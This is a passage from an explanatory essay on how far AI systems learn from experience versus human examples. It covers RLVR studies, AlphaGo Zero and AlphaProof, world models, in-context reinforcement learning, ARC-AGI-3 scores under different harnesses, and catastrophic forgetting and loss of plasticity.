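Sun and colleagues mention an earlier positive result from *ProRL* (2025), in which longer RL training let a model solve two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. They consider such evidence harder to interpret because the training data mixed many kinds of problem. In their own experiments, models trained with RL on simulations of bouncing balls could solve harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

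### Better steps and longer solutions

Making existing skills more reliable can produce a new ability, and much of the disagreement comes from treating the two as alternatives. A person who gets each turn of the lock right 60 per cent of the time opens it about once in 27,000 attempts, so pass@256 is about 1 per cent and the full sequence is practically out of reach. If practice on shorter locks raises that 60 per cent to 95, the same person opens the long lock more than one time in three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers this as a general account of RLVR, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a solution, and training on solvable problems makes each step more reliable until longer solutions become possible.

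The account predicts that RL needs a model to have the individual steps at the start, and controlled experiments largely support this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL taught models to combine skills only if earlier training had given them the individual skills. But having the skills isn't always enough. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models learned to apply functions one after another. With the same starting model and amount of training, accuracy on unfamiliar chains of four functions reached 14.8 per cent after RL on single functions and 42.6 per cent after RL on chains of three. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested operations on lists, such as inserting a number at a given position, and found that models that practised single operations usually got better at them but not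 reliably at longer combinations. The lock analogy therefore leaves out that, in real problems, a model also has to learn how one step fits with the next.

When models did practise combining steps, they sometimes went beyond the combinations they had seen. In the game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that RL helped a model solve problems with larger sets of numbers and new arrangements of the calculation, although some arrangements stayed difficult.

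*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) provides the best-controlled evidence on the role of pretraining, because it controlled exactly what each model learned at each stage. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult but within reach. With the same total computation, adding a training stage between pretraining and RL improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8 per cent over RL alone. In that setting at least, using some of the computation for more training on records worked better than using all of it for learning from experience.

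Studies of the networks' internal activity haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of activity whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in RL and clear by the end, and interprets them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors. These results are compatible, because a model could gain new patterns of activity and keep its old representation of errors. The 13 patterns may also have been linked to reasoning from the start, but too weakly to detect.

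### Can a system without a goal have prior knowledge?

In their interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that pretraining gives a model a good prior for learning from experience, because some of its early attempts will succeed. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior must be an initial belief that can turn out true or false. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test advice from people, and that advice counts as prior knowledge. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation has no goal, so no reply is right or wrong. He concluded that it can't have a prior because "there's no ground truth."

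The coverage coefficient makes Patel's suggestion precise. It compares a starting policy with the best policy for a reward, and that reward can be introduced after pretraining. Someone who learned the 90 per cent preference for the correct turns by watching other people, without knowing they were opening a lock, would still need an average of eight attempts instead of a million. Sutton is right that next-token prediction doesn't define a good action, but a policy can still help with a goal it wasn't learned for.

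Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) in response to the interview. He points out that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already shaped its brain. Nobody can rerun evolution for a machine, so developers pretrain models on text instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gets a model past the *cold start*, the stage at which a learner succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes.

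Sutton could reply that evolution selected brains by what happened to the animals that had them, so the prior it gave them comes from consequences, whereas a language model's prior comes from what people chose to write. But consequences have shaped writing too. People copy recipes that work and stop using proofs that fail. They also copy myths, so text is a less reliable guide than survival, but for proving theorems or writing software it contains a great deal of knowledge that evolution did not build into brains.

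Sutton's other argument is historical and harder to answer. Patel had told him that people who favour language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and want a pretrained model only as the starting point. Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge and adding learning from experience later is not bad in principle. In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge, and other methods that make better use of computation overtake theirs. He described this pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

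Like a researcher, a model can get stuck in one approach. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a double-edged sword because it makes the first successes possible, but a model that rarely samples anything unusual will rarely get a reward for it. Suppose people have recorded 18 of the lock's 20 turns correctly but are confidently wrong about the other two. A model trained on their records picks the correct direction 90 per cent of the time on the 18 turns and 0.1 per cent of the time on the other two. It opens the lock about once in 6.7 million attempts, roughly one-sixth as often as choosing at random. With only one such mistake, it would succeed about once in 7,400 attempts, still far more often than choosing at random.

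Human text is most useful to a learner when random attempts almost never succeed and people get most of the important steps right. Proving theorems fits this description well, since a random string of symbols is almost never a proof. Chess fits it less well because some games between players who move at random end in checkmate, so AlphaZero had wins to learn from without studying human games.

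## How far has learning without human examples gone?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without using any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

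### The self-play loop

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability P for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

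Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks ahead by simulating 1,600 continuations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average Q for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation picks the move with the highest

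Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move),

where c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.60 and move B 0.10. After 100 simulations, A has had 90 visits with an average value of 0.10, and B has had 10 with an average of 0.30. If c is 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/91, about 0.17, and B scores 0.30 + 0.10 × 10/11, about 0.39, so the next simulation starts with B. If B's average stays high, B might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits.

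The search finds better moves than the network alone because it uses the rules of Go. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, they also determine the winner, and the search uses that result instead of the network's estimate. Early in training, nearly all the useful information comes from these final results. Once the network can evaluate positions near the end of the game, searches from earlier positions become more accurate too.

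After each batch of games, the program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π × log P,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and π is each move's share of the visits. The second term is the loss for learning chess from a library, with the search's preferences in place of the recorded move. In the example, training raises the network's probability for B from 0.10 towards 0.75. The next search then starts from better suggestions, finds still better moves, and gives the network a better target.

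The program starts each search by mixing the network's move probabilities (75%) with random noise (25%), so that it keeps exploring moves the network rates near zero.

The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

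### Predicting experts and beating them

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the Go server KGS. They used the same formula, but set π to 1 for the move the person had played. On professional games that neither network had seen, the human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves. The self-taught network predicted 49.0 per cent after three days of training, and the larger self-taught network predicted 51.3 per cent after 40 days. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

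One network can predict experts' moves better than another and still play worse, which is strong evidence that prediction and play are different abilities. A network that correctly predicts a professional's mistakes is more accurate, but it plays worse if it makes those mistakes itself, as with beginners' blunders in chess.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how systems have to learn. Both networks learned by prediction, with the same formula and the same design, and differed mainly in whose choices they predicted. The comparison shows that an improving search is a better source of training data than a fixed collection of human games. It doesn't show that predictive training produces weak players, since the winner was also trained to predict. The human games also weren't the best available, because the KGS players were amateurs.

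A program that had never seen a person play predicted about half of professionals' moves correctly, because professionals are also trying to win. Learning to pursue a goal well gives a system much of what it needs to predict people who pursue the same goal well, but it would help far less in predicting what someone writes in a diary.

The results for predicting who wins are less clear. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games better, but the table lists a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177. Silver and colleagues had also given errors about the winner only a hundredth of their usual weight when training that network, to stop it from memorising results.

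The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of self-play either, because the old and new programs used different networks. To measure the effect of network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million stored self-play games. Using a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points to the program's strength, and predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added about 600 more. Because all four networks learned only from these records, self-play was needed only to produce the games.

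Much of the final AlphaGo Zero program's strength came from looking ahead. It had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest without searching. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

### What the human record lacked

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners soon learn about *ladders*, chases in which one player threatens to capture a group of stones move after move across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

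AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers can find many human chess concepts in its network's internal activity, although its training didn't steer it towards human ideas. AlphaZero had learned from experience much of the chess knowledge that people had already recorded.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for knowledge that people didn't have. They compared the line of play that its search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

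Schut and colleagues next tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept, and most concepts failed. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To check for novelty, they asked whether combinations of patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced the concept more accurately than combinations of patterns from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts.

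In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moves it to a more aggressive square first, and retreats to the natural one after the opponent attacks it with a pawn. The pawn's advance leaves the opponent's king slightly exposed, which justifies what seems like a wasted move. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

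Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. This is limited evidence because there were only four players and no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measured how well the players predicted AlphaZero's choices.

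The novelty test also has a weakness, because it measured both sets of games with AlphaZero's own network, which had trained on games like those in one set but not the other. Still, the grandmasters, who know the record of human play about as well as anyone, described some of the ideas as new and unnatural.

The grandmasters learned these ideas by studying examples, without playing millions of games. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the early network played them as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Knowledge that takes a great deal of experience to discover can be learned quickly from a record.

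### AlphaProof, a mixed case

Random attempts almost never produce a proof, so AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, learned from human examples before it learned from experience. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion weights that first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

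In the RL stage, AlphaProof is given what remains to be proved and chooses a *tactic*, a command that moves the proof forward. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs get a higher total reward. A tree search like AlphaZero's tries sequences of tactics, Lean checks them, and the network learns to predict the tactics from successful attempts. The system discards failed attempts. A tenth of each training batch still comes from human proofs.

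Self-play gives a chess program an endless supply of new positions, but a theorem prover has no opponent to supply it with new problems. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal problems. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so false statements are useful exercises too.

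Silver and Sutton's count of a hundred thousand human proofs and a hundred million generated ones suggests that learning came mostly from experience. Hubert and colleagues count steps and problems instead, and their figures suggest the same. Imitating human proofs took about 10 days of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, and the main RL stage took about 80,000 such days. But these comparisons leave out the pretraining text and the million problems that people chose to pose.

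For hard problems, AlphaProof can also continue learning after it sees the question. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and the prover trains on them before returning to the original. The table shows how results changed with the average computation per problem:

| Method and computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam competition problems solved |
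|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, for a combined score one point below a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and a language model had suggested answers where a problem asked for one. AlphaProof also needed two to three days of training on variants of each problem it solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, and on problems from past Olympiads it solved 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory.

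AlphaProof's solve rate rose throughout the RL stage, so learning from experience took it well beyond imitating human proofs. This doesn't show what it could have done without those proofs, and Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation for what followed. They also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics requires inventing new ones.

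### Why these methods stayed in simulators

Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. One reason is the amount of practice involved. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, which would take about 1,650 years if played one after another at half an hour each. Its search also depends on being able to return to a position and try something else, which a doctor can't do with a patient. And the rules of Go determine who won, while most real problems are open-ended and involve many goals that are hard to define.

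In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques might work for protein folding, energy use and new materials. DeepMind later made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. No fast, exact simulator exists for proteins, so records of experiments were more useful than self-play.

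In mathematics and programming, there is hardly any gap between practice and the real task. A proof that Lean accepts is a real proof, and a program that runs correctly in a test environment is a real program. Practice takes few resources and produces real results, which is probably a large part of why RL has progressed so quickly in both fields.

A system without a simulator can try to learn one. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2020, plans without being given the rules. For each simulated move, its network predicts the reward, the eventual result and the best next moves, without having to reconstruct the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned Atari video games. But it still had to learn by playing the real games, so it needed a simulator for practice.

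*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) presents Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and then practises inside it. Moving RL to a new kind of task, such as from video games to robots, usually takes a lot of expert tuning, but Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In the building game Minecraft, it learned without human examples to find diamonds, which requires a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools.

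A search for the plan with the highest predicted reward favours plans whose reward a learned simulator overestimates. Exact simulators don't have this problem. If the learned simulator wrongly predicts a large reward for one plan in 1,000, a search through 1,600 plans has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one such plan. Dreamer can correct these errors by acting in the real game, but a physical robot that did the same might break something.

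Other systems generate worlds to practise in. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into an environment that a person or an agent can explore for a few minutes. This could solve the shortage of places to practise. It also combines the two kinds of learning directly, since a model trained on recordings generates the world in which an agent gains experience. But the agent is then limited by gaps in the recordings. If they never show what happens when someone pulls a certain lever, the generated result is a guess, and more practice in the generated world won't show whether it is right.

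Robots have also started to learn from their own attempts outside simulators. In late 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that starts with human demonstrations and then improves through practice and human corrections at tasks such as making espresso. Like AlphaProof, it learns from both human examples and its own attempts.

None of this settles which reward a system should pursue when the goal is vague. Silver and Sutton suggest training a network to build the reward from measurements that suit the user's request. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the person is. They only sketch this idea and report no experiments.

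### Human design without human examples

"Without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper means without human knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied, including the rules, the scoring system, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also adapted the network from image recognition and tuned the search.

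None of this limits how well the program can play, because the rules don't specify which moves are good. Human examples can limit it. But the designers still determine what the program tries to do. AlphaGo Zero's reward was the same for winning by half a point as for winning by 50, so it had no reason to prefer the larger win. With a reward for the margin, the same algorithm would have learned a different style of play, again without human examples. Dreamer's designers likewise rewarded it for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, which gave it a good deal of information about the route.

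The word "zero" can also mean different things. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model.

Researchers have begun to automate some of the design too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind used a computer search to find the learning rule itself. Many agents learned in many environments using a shared rule, which the search adjusted to increase their reward. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well in environments not used in the search. People still chose the environments and defined the rewards.

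## Can a trained language model keep learning from what happens to it?

Sutton's complaint that surprises don't change a language model is about prediction as much as memory. In their interview, Patel pointed out that a model can give a reasonable answer when asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it had no prediction "in the substantive sense", because it wouldn't adjust if the user said something else. Patel asked whether next-token prediction doesn't already work this way, since the model guesses and then updates on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response.

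Patel was describing a model in training, and Sutton a model in use. During training, the loss −log p measures how surprising each token was, and the training algorithm uses that loss to adjust the weights. A deployed model still computes a probability for each token in its input, including the words a user types and the error messages a program returns, so its developers could measure how surprising those tokens were. But normally the weights don't change in response, so a surprising token can affect what the model does later only while it stays in the context.

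### How fixed weights can carry out a learning rule

A rule for learning can stay the same while what it has learned changes. Someone who wants to know how often a slot machine pays out can use the formula

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / n,

where n is the number of plays so far and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After a win, a loss and another win, the estimate has gone from 1 to 0.5 to 0.67. The formula is the same throughout. A network with fixed weights can do something similar, provided that training has set its weights to apply a rule of this kind to whatever is in the context.

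Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep learning from what happens to it in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a dark room, sees only its own position, and gets a reward when it reaches an invisible goal. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned many of these rooms separately, each with a different goal location. The researchers recorded all its episodes in each room, from the aimless early ones to the efficient late ones, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the episodes before it. To predict the later actions well, the transformer had to use what the earlier episodes had revealed about the goal.

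With its weights fixed, the transformer searched a new room until it found the goal, and went there more directly in later episodes. It needed fewer episodes than the algorithm it had learned from. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour did much worse, because the expert already knew where to go and never had to search. The context also had to hold more than one episode, since otherwise the transformer had no record of its own progress.

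Behaviour cloning is usually used to copy an expert, but here it copied how a learner improves. Training on records can therefore produce a system that learns from experience, if the records show a learner improving. Most published text shows little of this. Textbook proofs, for example, leave out failed attempts, while debugging threads and laboratory notebooks preserve more of them. RL on problems with checkable answers gives a model further practice, because it earns more reward when it abandons a failing approach and tries another.

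### Do language models explore?

To learn from experience, a learner has to choose actions that will produce informative results, as well as adapt to those results. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this ability to explore in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-context?* (2024), using a game in which the model chose between buttons. In the harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. They tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many different prompts, and only one combination of model and prompt explored satisfactorily. It was GPT-4 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarised how often each button had given a reward, instead of listing the raw history.

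The usual failure was to settle on a button too early and never return to the best one. This can easily happen to a player who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far. There is a 40 per cent chance that the best button pays nothing on its first press and an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the others pays, so both happen about 35 per cent of the time. The player will then never press the best button again, because its average stays at zero and a button that has paid once always has an average above zero.

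Thomas Schmied and colleagues found the same greediness in Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). The models could often work out which button a standard exploration formula recommended, but then pressed the one that had given the best rewards so far. Training them with RL on their own reasoning made them explore more. This suggests that the early failures came largely from what the models had practised, rather than from an inability to explore with fixed weights.

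### Learning a game without instructions

A player in the button game knows that payouts are good. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence, released a set of games in which players start with less information. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them, each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to find out what the keys do, which object it controls and what counts as winning.

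The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. Players need to know only basic things, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this test, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

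The score measures how much experience the player needed. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions earn a quarter of the credit, and ten times as many earn 1 per cent. Reasoning between actions doesn't count. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels they contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A model that finished only the tutorial level of every such game, as fast as a person, would score 6.7 per cent.

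When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results with two different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the game and control what it sees at each turn. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

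By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't name the harness, but GPT-6's score on it is 99.95 per cent, so the top scores probably don't come from the Standard harness.

Many other models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which a model infers a rule from a few given examples, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on the older test and 5.81 per cent on the newer one. Evidently, a model can infer rules from examples chosen for it and still be bad at collecting useful examples by acting, although a weaker harness may account for part of the gap.

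### Where does the adaptation happen?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, using the same weights. In the Standard harness, the model's visible replies stay in its input for later turns, so it can leave itself notes, but its private reasoning is discarded after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises older material when space runs short, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

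OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. With those two settings, it also produced a sixth as much output. The official harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish one level of one public game, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching its end.

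Astra's results show the effect at every setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of new reasoning hardly matters when the model keeps its earlier reasoning. When it doesn't, more reasoning usually helps, presumably because the model has to work out much of the game again each turn. Oddly, Astra does better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

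Astra therefore keeps what it learns about a game in its context, which accounts for most of the difference between the two scores. Its weights don't change during a game, so if the context were cleared, Astra would have to discover the rules again. But the ability to discover them is in the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning, so memory alone isn't enough.

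Whether 62.7 or 99.9 is the fairer score depends on what the test should measure. ARC Prize now reports both, but prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it treats them all alike and lets them write down anything they may need later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the earlier dispute was whether the foundation had used an older kind of connection that lacked features Claude's already had. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under.

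With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, so Astra plays well above the level of an ordinary player.

These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models won't change what they do when something unexpected happens. In the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a separate test, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze with guards, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra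 made predictions about the world and corrected them, which Sutton said language models don't do, though some of this took place in files outside the network.

### Had the models practised?

A high score could also mean that developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation keeps its test games private and deliberately makes them different from the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of similar games and use RL to train a model to explore them well. That model would already have learned much of what it is supposed to discover during the test.

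The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but his test can't show what training Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

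The foundation had seen how narrow such gains can be. With a harness that researchers at Duke had built by hand using a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but it scored 0.0 on another with or without the harness. The foundation also concluded that trouble reading the grid wasn't holding frontier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees, asserting in its full title that perception and not planning governs the benchmark. It reports a score of 16.53 in the foundation's competition, where programs must run within nine hours and without network access, so it may be describing a difficulty that smaller systems have but the largest models no longer do.

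The adaptation would still be real if it followed practice on similar games. The transformer in the dark room had practised on other dark rooms, and people who learn a new card game quickly have usually played others. But such practice would limit how far anyone can generalise from the score. The games are also deterministic, have definite endings and take people no more than about 20 minutes, so everything a player needs to learn fits into a summary. That isn't true of a job that takes years, and Sutton thinks learning of that kind requires changing the weights.

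### Why developers freeze the weights

Updating a network after each new experience sounds easy, since the training rule is already there. The trouble is that the same weights store many different things. A small model of delivery times shows what goes wrong:

minutes = w₁ + w₂ × snow,

where snow is 1 on snowy days and 0 on dry ones. After a long dry autumn, the model has learned w₁ = 30 and w₂ = 0, which is right for dry days. The first delivery in snow takes 50 minutes. The prediction is 20 too low, and both weights contributed to it equally, so training raises each of them by 10. The model now predicts 50 minutes for snow, but also 40 minutes for dry days, although nothing about dry days has changed.

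This is *catastrophic forgetting*, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in neural networks in 1989. The model can represent both facts exactly with w₁ = 30 and w₂ = 20, and training on a mixture of dry and snowy days would produce those weights. Pretraining avoids the problem by mixing its data. A system that learns from its own experience instead gets long runs of similar data, such as many snowy days followed by many days of other weather.

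Rich Sutton, who founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's interview with the two of them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His main remedy is to give each weight its own *step size*, which controls how far one experience can move that weight, and to let the system learn the step sizes. If w₁ has a step size near zero because it has been reliable for months, nearly the whole correction goes to w₂. It rises to 20, and the model gets both kinds of day right. In a network with billions of weights, most would hardly move at any one time.

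It isn't obvious that an algorithm can find good step sizes for a network that large. Javed says developers couldn't simply apply such an algorithm to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else. They would have to train a new model from scratch, which the two of them present as work for the next few years, not something they have already done.

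### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it needs to remember old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this *loss of plasticity* in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), published in *Nature*. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart images from two of 1,000 categories. The network trained on one pair of categories, was tested on new images from that pair, and then moved on to the next.

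With standard training, scores fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. This indicates that earlier learning made the network worse at learning later tasks. In another experiment, a larger network learned five new categories at a time until it had learned 100. It was then about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

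Part of the reason is that a network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different patterns and training can build on whichever are useful. After long training, some units never respond, others duplicate one another, and many weights have grown so large that ordinary updates hardly affect them. Dohare and colleagues' solution, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness by multiplying its average response strength by the size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per update, the method replaces about one unit every 20 updates in a layer of 500.

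With this change, the network kept its plasticity and continued to learn new pairs well through thousands of tasks. But the experiment never retested it on old pairs, so it doesn't show whether the change also prevents forgetting. Replacing less active units could even increase forgetting if some of them are needed only rarely. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and a long series of unrelated tasks is harder than what most deployed systems would face.

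### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton and Javed's *big world hypothesis* is a more general argument for learning without end. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can learn all of it, so each must rely on approximations, and an approximation that works well in one part of the world will work poorly in another.

The argument applies even if the world never changes. For example, suppose a device can store only one number, which it uses to predict the temperature. Its owner spends half the year in a city where it is always 10 degrees and half in one where it is always 30. The best permanent setting is 20, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. A device that adjusts its number after each reading is wrong for a few days after each move and right for the rest of the year. A larger device could store a number for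 each city, but according to the hypothesis there will always be more cities than it can store numbers for.

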